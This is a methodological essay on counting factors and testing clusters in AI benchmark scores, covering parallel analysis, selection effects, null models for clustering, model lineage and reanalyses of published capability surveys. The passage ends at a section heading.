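| Version | Correct without minor factors | Correct with minor factors | Correct with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, components | 66% | 60% | 39% |
| Original, common factors | 78% | 23% | 46% |
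| Revised, components | 77% | 21% | 44% |

A test sensitive enough to find a real second factor will also find a trivial one, and more data can make this worse. The revised version was right 54% of the time with 300 cases and 48% with 900, apparently because larger samples let it detect more minor factors. Lim and Jahng recommend the original component version, but would treat its answer as correct to within one factor. That seems sensible, though even that margin may be optimistic for AI studies, most of which have fewer than 100 independent models. A later factor that passes the original test is unlikely to be noise, while one that passes only the revised or common-factor version might be real but might also be too minor to matter.

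### Null data for selected features

So far, the analyst has used every column of the table. Researchers often start with many more candidate features and keep the ones that seem to agree with one another or stay stable from task to task. When they do, they have to apply the same selection to the null data.

For example, suppose an analyst records 100 unrelated features of behaviour for 30 models and keeps the ten with the strongest loadings on the first component. The first eigenvalue of the full table is about 7.7, even though the data are noise. This eigenvalue is the sum of the 100 squared loadings, and the ten strongest features usually contribute more than 3 of it, so a table of only those ten usually has a first eigenvalue above 3. For ten noise features chosen without regard to their loadings, the first eigenvalue would exceed about 2.6 only one time in twenty. If the analyst runs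 parallel analysis by shuffling only the ten chosen columns, the result will look significant, because the analyst selected the features before shuffling. The analyst should instead shuffle all 100 columns, choose the best ten from the shuffled table, record their first eigenvalue, and repeat this many times.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measures how much selecting questions for high discrimination can inflate their estimated discrimination. The researchers randomly split their models in half and used one half to find the 25 questions with the highest discrimination, meaning those that most sharply separated safer from less safe models. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The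 study's factor analysis did not depend on this selection because it used nearly all the questions.

### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies parallel analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single measure. The first component captures about half of the variance, far more than any component in the random data. Its main weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems. The second component is "borderline significant", and the rest are about as large as noise would produce.

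The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the post's author said of the component, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

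That ordering is less persuasive than it looks, because successive versions of Claude have similar scores, and even a component produced by chance would tend to place them close together. If the top five had all been Gemini models, someone would presumably have noticed that pattern too. It is still striking that one developer took the top five places, since Epoch AI calculated the component from benchmark scores alone.

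The comparison with random data is also hard to interpret, because it may be biased in both directions. The first component accounts for half of the variance, which makes the threshold for the second too high, so the evidence for "Claudiness" may be better than borderline. However, the treatment of missing scores may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Epoch AI included any model with at least eight scores and filled each gap using the five most similar models, so a large part of some rows may be estimates. If the nearest neighbours of one Claude model are other Claude models, this exaggerates the family resemblance. Epoch AI says only that the random data had the same shape as the real data. Unless the random tables also had the same gaps, filled in the same way, the comparison was biased in favour of the real data.

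Epoch AI uses the result to discuss why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them at once. Parallel analysis, like factor analysis in general, can't distinguish the two. Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding (programming that a model carries out over many steps) and didn't get exceptional maths ability as a by-product. I think "slight" is about right, because the component might not stand out from random data in a better comparison.

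More versions of Claude would do little to explain the second component. Epoch AI would need scores for every model on the same agentic, visual and maths benchmarks, with no gaps to fill. It could then simulate tables with one general factor and the same model families, and see how often the second component was as large as the real one. It could also apply the present weights, unchanged, to later models. If other developers' models scored highly after similar training in agentic coding, the component would reflect a training priority and not something peculiar to Claude. To distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for correlates with general capability.

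### Two or three factors in eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by contrast, covers 134 models but only eight benchmarks. The researchers first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, allowing for the difficulty and discrimination of each question. They then ran a factor analysis on these estimates and settled on three factors.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
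|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String match |

OR-Bench-Hard is reversed because it rewards a model for answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, which strict models tend to refuse.

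Parallel analysis gave three factors in its common-factor version and two in its component version, which is roughly the disagreement the sum constraint would predict. Two factors explain 69% of the variance, so the first two components must take at least 5.5 of the 8 units, leaving at most 2.5 for the other six. The random threshold for a third component is about 1.2 in a table of this size, so the third would need nearly half of what is left. Both results are weak evidence about whether there is a third factor, because the component version could hardly have kept one and the common-factor version readily accepts minor factors.

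Other criteria also fail to settle whether there are two or three factors. One standard index of fit rises from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, passing the customary threshold of 0.95, but another never reaches its threshold. When the researchers modelled the individual questions, one criterion favoured two dimensions, but predictions for held-out models continued to improve with a third. Shuffling the answers to the 5,055 questions gave an upper bound of 22 components. With that many questions, a component can pass by explaining only about 1% of the variance, and a batch of similar questions could account for that much. The researchers concede that they "cannot cleanly adjudicate between two or three dimensions".

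I worry more about what the third factor consists of. It rests mainly on the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. If the 134 models were independent, the true correlation would be between about 0.46 and 0.68, allowing for sampling error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But these are the only two benchmarks scored by string match, in which a program looks for set phrases. If some models refuse in standard wording and others decline in their own words, the program could score the second group incorrectly on both benchmarks and create a correlation that has little to do with harm.

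The table shows that the other factors also follow the scoring methods to some extent, but refusal strictness is more plausibly real. A judge that favored certain models' style would raise their scores on all four benchmarks, but OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, as expected if some models simply refuse more. Truthfulness, like contextual harm, has only two benchmarks, but the two truthfulness benchmarks use different scoring methods.

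The models are not independent, either. Four developers supplied 88 of the 192 models in the full roster, and Nous Research and NVIDIA built several of the others from Meta's Llama. A 40-question test did not distinguish the models in 41 pairs, and in 24 of those pairs both models came from the same developer.

The quickest way to check whether the third factor is real would be to rescore the roughly 96,000 existing AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers (720 questions for each of 134 models) with a language-model judge. If the two benchmarks then shared nothing beyond refusal strictness, the third factor would be an artefact of string matching. If they still shared something else, the next step would be to add at least two more benchmarks of contextual harm, with different scoring methods, and repeat the analysis with one model per family. Adding more models from the families already tested wouldn't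 resolve the question.

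## Comparing clusters with data that have none

Parallel analysis tests whether scores are related at all. A researcher who sorts AI models, patients or failures into types makes a different claim, that the cases form separate groups rather than a continuum. A clustering algorithm can't support that claim by itself, because it returns groups from any data. The researcher also has to run the same algorithm on data that have no groups, and the result depends heavily on how they construct those data.

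### How the algorithms form groups

The privacy scores of the fictitious models A to F run from 30 to 70 in steps of 8, so no gap is wider than any other. To divide them in two, k-means starts with two provisional centres, say 30 and 70, and assigns each model to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until no model changes cluster. The result is 30, 38 and 46 in one cluster and 54, 62 and 70 in the other. These clusters account for 77% of the variance, and an ordinary t-test between them gives p = 0.02. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (Masoero, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) points out that different starting centres can lead k-means to different clusters, even with the same data.

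Hierarchical clustering starts with each model in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until one is left. Ward's method, a common version, merges the pair that least increases the variance within clusters. The result is a tree, which the analyst can cut at different heights to get any number of clusters.

Neither algorithm can return a result of no groups, so that decision depends on the rule the analyst uses to choose the number of clusters. Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit. Three clusters would account for 91% of the variance in the privacy scores, and six for all of it. Many analysts look for an "elbow" where the improvement levels off, a rule that Tibshirani and Walther (2005) attribute to statistical folklore. Others maximise a measure such as the Calinski–Harabasz index, which is the ratio of the variance between clusters to the variance within them, adjusted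 for the number of clusters. That index is undefined for a single cluster, so an analyst who maximises it will always find at least two.

### One bell curve, split in two

Suppose the scores of 100 models on some test follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There are no groups. If the analyst asks for two clusters, k-means will cut the models roughly at the mean. The average of the upper half of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or 0.80, and the average of the lower half is −0.80, so the two "clusters" are 1.6 standard deviations apart. Each centre is 0.80 from the overall mean, which makes the variance between clusters 0.80², or 0.64. The split therefore "explains" 64% of the variance. The other 36% is within the halves, giving each a standard deviation of 0.60. With 50 models in each half,

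t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

The p-value is far below one in a billion. With 1,000 models, t would be about 42.

The calculation is correct, but the t-test assumes that the models were grouped without using their scores. Here k-means put the high scores in one group and the low scores in the other, so the difference was inevitable. Statisticians call this double dipping, which means using the same data to define the groups and to test whether they differ.

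Comparing the halves on a second test avoids the circularity but doesn't show that there are groups. If the two tests correlate at 0.5, the halves' means on the second test will differ by 0.8 standard deviations, and t will be above 4. That difference is real and would recur in a new sample. But it reflects a correlation between two continuous scores, and the cut at the mean is still arbitrary.

*Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) gives the equivalent result for scores on several tests. When the scores follow a single normal distribution, the best split into two clusters explains 0.64 times the first principal component's share of the variance. So two clusters seem to fit better when the tests correlate more strongly, even though the data have no clusters.

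### Remedies for double dipping

Finding the clusters in one sample and testing the difference in another, either newly collected or set aside beforehand, works for many claims but not for this one, because the analyst normally has only the new models' scores to assign them to the old clusters. Assigning each model to the nearer centre splits the new sample close to its mean and produces another gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. New models help only if the analyst compares them on something not used to assign them, and even then a continuum could explain the difference.

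Thinning splits each score instead of the sample. If a score X contains normal noise with a known variance σ², the analyst draws a random number Z with the same variance and forms X + Z and X − Z. The noise in the two versions is independent, because its covariance is σ² − σ² = 0. The analyst can then find clusters in the first version and test them in the second. A simpler form for AI tests is to cluster the models on the odd-numbered questions and compare them on the even-numbered ones. Both forms produce versions that are noisier than the original score, so weak groups are harder to find. The form that uses Z also fails if the analyst has the wrong value for σ².

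Selective inference corrects the p-value without splitting the data. The analyst calculates how often a difference this large would arise, counting only data sets that the algorithm would divide into the same clusters. In the bell-curve example, all such data sets have a large difference, so 1.6 standard deviations is no longer surprising. The correction must be derived separately for each clustering algorithm, and it usually assumes normal noise whose variance the analyst knows or can estimate well.

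Thinning and selective inference both test whether two clusters have different true averages. AI models do differ in ability, and if they differ gradually, the ones that do well on the odd-numbered questions will also do well on the even-numbered ones. The analyst can then reject the hypothesis that the differences were all noise without having any evidence of separate groups. Testing for groups requires null data in which the models differ, perhaps by a lot, but don't form groups.

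### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed one such comparison. Let W*ₖ* be the total squared distance between the models and the centres of their clusters when there are *k* clusters. The analyst calculates its logarithm for the real table and for many reference tables without groups:

Gap(*k*) = average log W*ₖ* in the reference tables − log W*ₖ* in the real table

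The usual rule is to choose the smallest *k* whose gap is at least as large as the gap for *k* + 1, allowing for simulation error. Unlike the elbow method, this rule can select a single cluster.

The simplest reference tables spread the models evenly through a box whose sides are parallel to the test axes, which makes the tests independent. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 and the scores follow one normal distribution. The first principal component has 95% of the variance, so splitting the models into two clusters explains 0.64 × 0.95, or 60%, of the total variance. In the square box, two clusters explain only about 38%. The gap statistic will therefore favour at least two clusters even though the data have none.

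Analysts can avoid this by turning the box to line up with the principal components. The box is then long and thin, two clusters explain 71% of its variance, and the statistic correctly favours one cluster. But this reference can hide real groups. For example, if two equal groups have averages 2.5 standard deviations apart on a single test, two clusters explain 71% of the variance, compared with 75% for evenly spread scores, so the statistic again favours one cluster. Utro (2011), in *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era*, reports that on leukaemia data with three known classes, the aligned version, combined with one form of hierarchical clustering, chose a single cluster. The reference is a setting in R Documentation's *clusGap*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, so a paper that reports only "the gap statistic" doesn't tell readers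 which reference it used, and they need to know that.

### SigClust and the single-peaked null

SigClust, which Liu and co-workers published in 2008, defines a cluster as a single normal distribution. The analyst estimates the variances and correlations of the real scores, simulates tables from one normal distribution with those values, and splits the real table and each simulated one into two clusters. The cluster index is the variance within the two clusters as a share of the total variance. If the index is lower for the real table than for 95% of the simulated ones, the analyst rejects the hypothesis of a single group.

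Strictly, though, the analyst has rejected only a single *normal* group. Helgeson and Bair wanted a method that would accept a single group of another shape, so their null hypothesis is any distribution with one peak. For each test, they smooth the real distribution of scores just enough to leave one peak and draw new scores from the smoothed version. They then restore the correlations between tests and compare cluster indices as in SigClust.

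They tried both tests and some others on simulated tables without clusters. A sound test at the 5% level should report clusters in about five out of 100 such tables.

| Data without groups | SigClust, sample covariance | SigClust, hard threshold | Single-peaked null | In-group proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, correlated | 0 | 89 | 0 | 98 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
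| Surface of a sphere | 41 | 83 | 7 | 1 |

The second row matters most for AI scores. Its 100 tables each had 200 rows and 100 columns, and 40 of the columns correlated at only 0.2. The in-group proportion is the share of a cluster's members whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same cluster. According to Helgeson and Bair, its null ignores the covariance between features, and it reported clusters in 98 of the 100 tables. SigClust's null includes correlations, but its result depended on how the analyst estimated them. A third method of estimation, soft thresholding, gave 30 false positives. The choice of method matters when there are more tests than models, because the sample covariance is then a poor estimate and the analyst has to use some such method.

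In Petrova and Burden's table of 24 models and 37 behaviours, the first component accounted for 60% of the variance. If the models' positions on that component follow a bell curve, splitting them at the mean would explain about 38% of the variance across all the behaviours, even though there are no groups. Two clusters can never explain more variance than the first component does, and in shuffled data of that size the first component explains only about 14%. An analyst who compared the clusters with shuffled columns would therefore "find" two types of model almost regardless of whether they exist.

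The single-peaked null also has weaknesses. In another simulation, which used Ward's method to form the clusters, testing against this null gave 12 false positives in 50 tables. The test also can't detect two equal groups less than two standard deviations apart, because their combined distribution has only one peak. For tables with very many features, Helgeson and Bair first keep the features that differ between the two proposed clusters, and they don't repeat that selection on the null data. This produced no false positives, but they tried it on only 30 tables without groups. They also report that Tibshirani and colleagues showed that no usable worst case exists among single-peaked distributions of several variables, so clusters that are significant against one null may not be significant against another.

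### The depression biotypes

*Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) reported that depression comes in four types. The researchers had brain scans of 1,188 people, and looked for subtypes in 220 patients whose depression had not responded to at least two drugs. For each patient they calculated 33,154 connectivity features, which measure how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together at rest. They kept the features that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms at p < 0.005. Because each feature was tested against all 17 symptoms, up to about 2,700 could have passed by chance.

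Drysdale and colleagues then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of brain features and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. This gave each patient two brain scores, one related to anhedonia (loss of pleasure) and the other to anxiety. They used Ward's method to group the patients by these scores into four clusters, which they called biotypes. They chose four because that number maximised the ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them, while keeping each cluster large enough to study.

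They also had outside evidence. When they scanned 50 patients again a few weeks later, 90% fell into the same biotype. Another 124 patients received magnetic brain stimulation as a treatment. In biotype 1, 33 of 40 improved, compared with 25 of 41 in biotype 3, 8 of 27 in biotype 4 and 4 of 16 in biotype 2.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, noticed that nobody had tested the clusters against data from a single group. They added these tests when they repeated the procedure on a new sample of 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both.

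The problem arose before the clustering, in the steps that related brain features to symptoms. Dinga and colleagues selected 150 of 37,675 features, so with the 17 symptoms they had almost as many variables as patients. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and the standard test, which ignores the selection of features, gave p < 0.0001. They then shuffled the symptoms among the patients 1,999 times, repeating both the selection and the canonical correlation analysis for each shuffle. In 64% of the shuffles, the first correlation was at least as high as in the real data. In patients left out of the fitting, the two correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

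The Calinski–Harabasz index was highest for three clusters, at 109. The silhouette index, which measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next one, was also highest for three, at 0.34 out of a possible 1. Dinga and colleagues simulated 187 patients from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the real brain scores, clustered them in the same way, recorded the best value of each index, and repeated this many times. The p-values were 0.45 for the Calinski–Harabasz index and 0.19 for the silhouette index, so clusters as distinct as those in the real data were not unusual in data with no clusters.

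This study used a new sample instead of reanalysing the original one, which limits what it can show about Drysdale and colleagues' patients. A quarter of the Dutch patients had only an anxiety disorder, about 30% weren't depressed at the time of the scan, and the symptom questionnaire was different. Failing to reject the hypothesis of a single group also doesn't prove that there is only one. The criticism of the original method is more damaging, because Drysdale and colleagues chose four clusters on the grounds that four maximised an index, and some number of clusters will do that in any data.

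The treatment results are harder to dismiss, and Dinga and colleagues accept that the brain scores may well carry clinical information. But if the chance of responding changes smoothly along those scores, four arbitrary regions will also differ in response rate, just as the two halves of the bell curve differed on a second test. Using the biotypes may then do harm, because the predicted chance of improvement would jump from 80% to 20% for a patient whose scores moved slightly across a border. Dinga and colleagues would rather predict from the continuous scores. The 90% agreement between scans doesn't show that the biotypes are distinct groups, since people also keep roughly the same position on a continuum.

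Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later used this test in *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*. They clustered 801 patients on 41 measures chosen from theory and settled on six biotypes. The silhouette index gave p = 0.016 against a normal distribution with the same covariance, and p < 0.0001 against permuted scores. Permuting the scores breaks their correlations, which makes the null easier to reject and the same clusters look far more convincing.

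Even the stricter result is modest evidence for six types. The average silhouette was 0.065, so patients were hardly closer to their own cluster than to the next. Every solution with five or more clusters also outperformed the null, and Tozzi and colleagues preferred six partly because it included a cluster they had predicted. With a large sample, a test can also reject a normal distribution just because the scores are skewed. Other studies have found fewer subtypes. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three in each of two data sets and cites another study that found two.

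### Choosing a null for AI models

Shared lineage is one of two features of AI data that can produce misleading results even when the null data keep the correlations between scores. A hundred models descended from 20 base models might form 20 tight clusters, and any of these tests would correctly reject a single group. But the clusters would be model families rather than types of behaviour. As with factors, the analyst can keep one model per family, and can also check whether the clusters include models from several developers.

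Many behaviour scores are percentages, which can also make one group look like two. Suppose models vary continuously in caution, so that the log-odds of refusing a borderline request follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About 23% of the models will then refuse less than a tenth of such requests, another 23% will refuse more than nine-tenths, and only 11% will refuse between 40% and 60%. The refusal rates have two peaks even though caution has one. SigClust would tend to reject a single group because the rates aren't normal, and the single-peaked test would tend to reject it because the rates have two peaks. Helgeson and Bair warn against using their test on categorical data. The analyst should instead cluster the log-odds, or simulate refusals from a model with one continuous trait and cluster the simulated rates.

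The same kind of simulation works for clusters of failures. If an analyst groups questions by which models get them wrong, the algorithm will separate hard questions from easy ones even when a single ability determines every answer, and the analyst could easily label the two groups as different kinds of mistake. A fair comparison would simulate questions with the real difficulties and models with the real overall abilities, generate right and wrong answers from those alone, and cluster the questions in the same way. Only clusters more distinct than the simulated ones would be evidence of separate kinds of failure.

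## Surveys of capability scores across models

Language models that score well on one capability test usually score well on others. Published counts of the factors needed to account for this pattern range from one to eight. Much of the variation comes from differences in the tests, the models and the rule used to decide when to stop adding factors, so two studies can report different counts even if the models' abilities have the same structure.

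Burnell and colleagues drew their scores from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed a much larger sample. Three papers from 2026 use newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* takes its scores mostly from developers' own reports and compares models from different periods. *AI Cartography*, by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, analyses answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked openly available models.

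| Study | Models | Tests | Method and stopping rule | Factors kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, Hull method | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | A general factor | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
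| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | Principal components, parallel analysis | 1 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | Principal components, parallel analysis | 1 | 92% |
| Krakauer, September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | Principal components | Too few models to test | 64% |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 | Confirmatory factor analysis of single questions | 1 general, 6 specific | – |

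Hardy and colleagues judged their factors by how well the factors reproduced the correlations between tests, so the table gives no share of variance for them. The other percentages aren't strictly comparable with each other, because a principal component includes some of the variance that belongs to one test alone, and this raises its share more when there are fewer tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, the first component accounts for 61% of the variance of 27 tests but 70% of the variance of four.

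Burnell and colleagues' three-factor result is also closer to Ilić and Gignac's one-factor result than it looks. The average correlation in Burnell and colleagues' data was 0.56, so a single component would have captured at least 58% of the variance, not far from Ilić and Gignac's 66%. Burnell and colleagues used an oblique rotation, which divided that shared variance among three factors with correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 between them. Another analyst could have described the same data as showing one general ability with some specialisation.

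### Tests and stopping rules

Three HELM tasks, of a kind the later surveys leave out, measure a model's error in predicting the next piece of a text, in bits per byte. Scores on these tasks correlate at 0.91 to 0.96, and they dominate the factor that Burnell and colleagues called language modelling. Models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) tended to score lower on this factor and higher on the reasoning factor. A battery without such tasks can't reveal the language modelling factor, however many models are tested. The factor may be partly an artefact of the scoring method the three tasks share.

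Newer batteries consist largely of tests that developers want their models to pass, and a different sort of test might not fit the general factor so well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapts Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which the participant completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks, but the comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.68.

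The stopping rules also use different criteria. The Hull method, which Burnell and colleagues used, compares solutions with different numbers of factors and finds the point where another factor no longer improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Parallel analysis tests whether the next component is larger than noise would produce, and a dominant first component makes it hard for the second to pass. In the 156-model study, the first factor's 75% leaves roughly 2.3 of the 10 units of variance for all the other components, and the second would need about 1.3 of them to pass the standard component version of the test. In Krakauer's five-test battery, the first component took 4.50 of the 5 units and the threshold for the second was 1.48, so the second would have failed even if it had captured all the remaining variance. These results are good evidence of a large first component,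 but they provide very little evidence about whether smaller abilities exist beneath it.

The Hull method selected three factors, but Burnell and colleagues' three-factor solution fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a common threshold. They attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which is less sensitive to sample size and also gave three factors. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one algorithm, but it could still be a quirk of these 29 models, because both methods used the same scores.

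### Range restriction

The range of models in a sample can change the strength of a general factor without any change in how abilities relate to one another. For example, suppose each test score has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from the model's size and 0.2 from influences that no other test shares. Size alone then makes any two scores correlate at 0.8. If the researcher restricts the sample to models of more similar size, so that the size-related variance falls to a quarter, it contributes 0.2 instead of 0.8. The unshared part is still 0.2, so the correlation becomes

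0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5

With ten such tests, the first component's share falls from 82% to 55%. A wider sample with four times the size-related variance would raise the correlation to 0.94 and the first component's share to 95%.

The restriction needed to do this is quite ordinary. The largest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest. If size matters on a logarithmic scale and the models are evenly spread along it, keeping only those within a 36-fold range, such as 5 billion to 180 billion parameters, would cut the variance to a quarter.

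The right range of models to sample depends on the question. Finding out whether any language model that writes good code is also likely to know chemistry requires a wide sample. But a general factor from a wide sample will make the abilities of this year's leading models look more closely linked than they are, so someone choosing between those models needs a narrow sample.

Krakauer tested a related influence, release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. The five tests were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition maths), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each test's scores. After Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each test's scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of tests remained positive,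 averaging 0.71.

So the general factor reflects more than progress over time. But controlling for release date doesn't control for a model's size, or for the money and effort that went into it. Anthropic released three versions of Claude 3 at the same time, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, and all three are in Krakauer's data. They differ in ability in all areas, which a trend over time can't explain. The 77% is therefore probably still inflated by scale. Including size in the factor model, as Kearns does, addresses this more directly.

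### Did the general factor fall from 92% to 64%?

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. Among models released in the year to March 2024, when developers mostly competed by building larger models, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on four tests. That share fell to 80% for models released from April to September 2024, and to 64% for later models, including the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that developers were specialising in different strengths.

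The 64% figure is close to what noise would produce from four models. Four models can differ from their average in only three independent directions, so the variance of the four tests falls into at most three components. Even if the tests were unrelated, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the two-factor pattern descriptive.

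The second eigenvalue for this period also looks too large. Krakauer gives it as 1.88, well above Kaiser's threshold of 1. But the eigenvalues of four standardised tests must add up to 4, and the first accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the other three. The main text's figures for separate periods are too high by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. The appendix uses the normal scale and gives 0.24 for a value that appears as 0.28 in the main text. On that scale, 1.88 becomes 1.41, and the second eigenvalue for the earliest period drops from 1.24 to 0.83, below the threshold.

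The earlier decline, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in one period and seven in the next. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.73. For a single pair of tests, a difference that size is less than one standard error in samples this small. Averaging over six pairs reduces the error only a little, because the pairs all come from the same few models. Sampling noise remains a simpler explanation, although Krakauer argues that the decline must reflect real divergence because models released within six months of each other show almost no trend over time.

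Range restriction could also have lowered the figure. Average scores on the five-test battery rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks on an easy test, their scores differ less, and mistakes in the answer key or the wording of a question account for more of the remaining differences. The correlations would then weaken even if the models' abilities were as closely linked as before. When Krakauer pooled the periods, the first component on the four tests stayed above 90% throughout.

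Two further results seem to support specialisation but don't add much. When Krakauer removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing a component with nearly equal weights forces what is left of the five scores to sum to about zero for every model, so if one is above average, the others must be below it on average. The correlations must then average about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the data, so they are little evidence for Krakauer's view that models gain one skill at the expense of another. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting, at 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, although 19 models are few for such fine distinctions.

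Krakauer also reports that the general factor "rotated" by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the weights barely changed. Models may well have specialised, since Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component is some evidence of it and reasoning models plainly gained more on some tests than on others. But these data can't show that the general factor weakened as a result.

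### Lineage and the effective number of models

Adding more models to a survey may not fix a small sample, because many models are closely related. Developers release several sizes of one design, and outsiders fine-tune openly available models (train them a little further) or merge them. If the original model is unusually good at both arithmetic and coding, the models derived from it probably are too. Counting each of them as a separate observation makes a single coincidence look like a general link between the two skills.

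The loss of information is easy to calculate for two unrelated tests. The correlation between them is the average of *n* products, one per model, where each product multiplies the model's two standardised scores. If the models are independent, that average has a variance of 1/*n*. Now suppose the models come in families of *m*, and that relatives' scores correlate at ρ*x* on one test and ρ*y* on the other. The products of two relatives then have a covariance of ρ*x*ρ*y*. Each model has *m* − 1 relatives, so the variance of the average rises to (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ*x*ρ*y*)/*n*. The number of independent models that would give the same variance is

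*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ*x*ρ*y*)

If 80 models come from sixteen families of five, and scores within families correlate at 0.8 on both tests, the effective number of independent models is 80/(1 + 4 × 0.64), or about 22. An analyst who assumes 80 independent models will treat any correlation stronger than 0.22 as significant at the 5% level, but the threshold for 22 models should be 0.42. About 30% of unrelated pairs of tests would pass the lower threshold, instead of 5%.

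Adding more models from the same families barely increases the effective sample size. If each family grew from five models to ten, the sample would double to 160, but the effective number would rise only to about 24. However many models were added to each family, it could never exceed 25, the number of families divided by ρ*x*ρ*y*. Doubling the number of families instead would raise it to 45. A leaderboard with thousands of entries may therefore hold far less evidence than its size suggests. For instance, 4,200 models descended from 60 base models, 70 from each, would be equivalent to about 93 independent models if the correlations within families were again 0.8.

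Burnell and colleagues' 29 models came from eight developers, with 21 from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. If each developer counts as a family and the correlations within families are 0.5, the formula adapted for families of unequal size gives an effective number of about 13 models, compared with 27 tests. The 0.5 is only a guess. It may be too high, since one developer's models often differ greatly in size, or too low, since the InstructGPT models are derived directly from GPT-3 models.

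Related models can also determine what a factor seems to measure. Burnell and colleagues published each model's score on their reasoning factor, in units close to standard deviations. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 and its predecessor text-davinci-002 scored 3.11. The next-highest model scored 1.04, and most of the others were slightly below zero. The two davinci models account for 78% of the factor's variance across all 29 models. Another InstructGPT model, the small ada version, scored −4.00 on the language-modelling factor and alone accounts for more than half of that factor's variance.

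This would explain why the reasoning factor combines maths with seemingly unrelated tests of social bias, truthfulness and the recognition of toxic comments. Perhaps all of these need reasoning, as Burnell and colleagues suggest for bias and truthfulness. Or perhaps OpenAI's training made two large models better at several unrelated tasks, and the factor mainly separates those two models from the rest. A quick test would be to repeat the analysis without the InstructGPT models. If the same three factors appeared, we could be much more confident in them.

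### Four thousand models on one leaderboard

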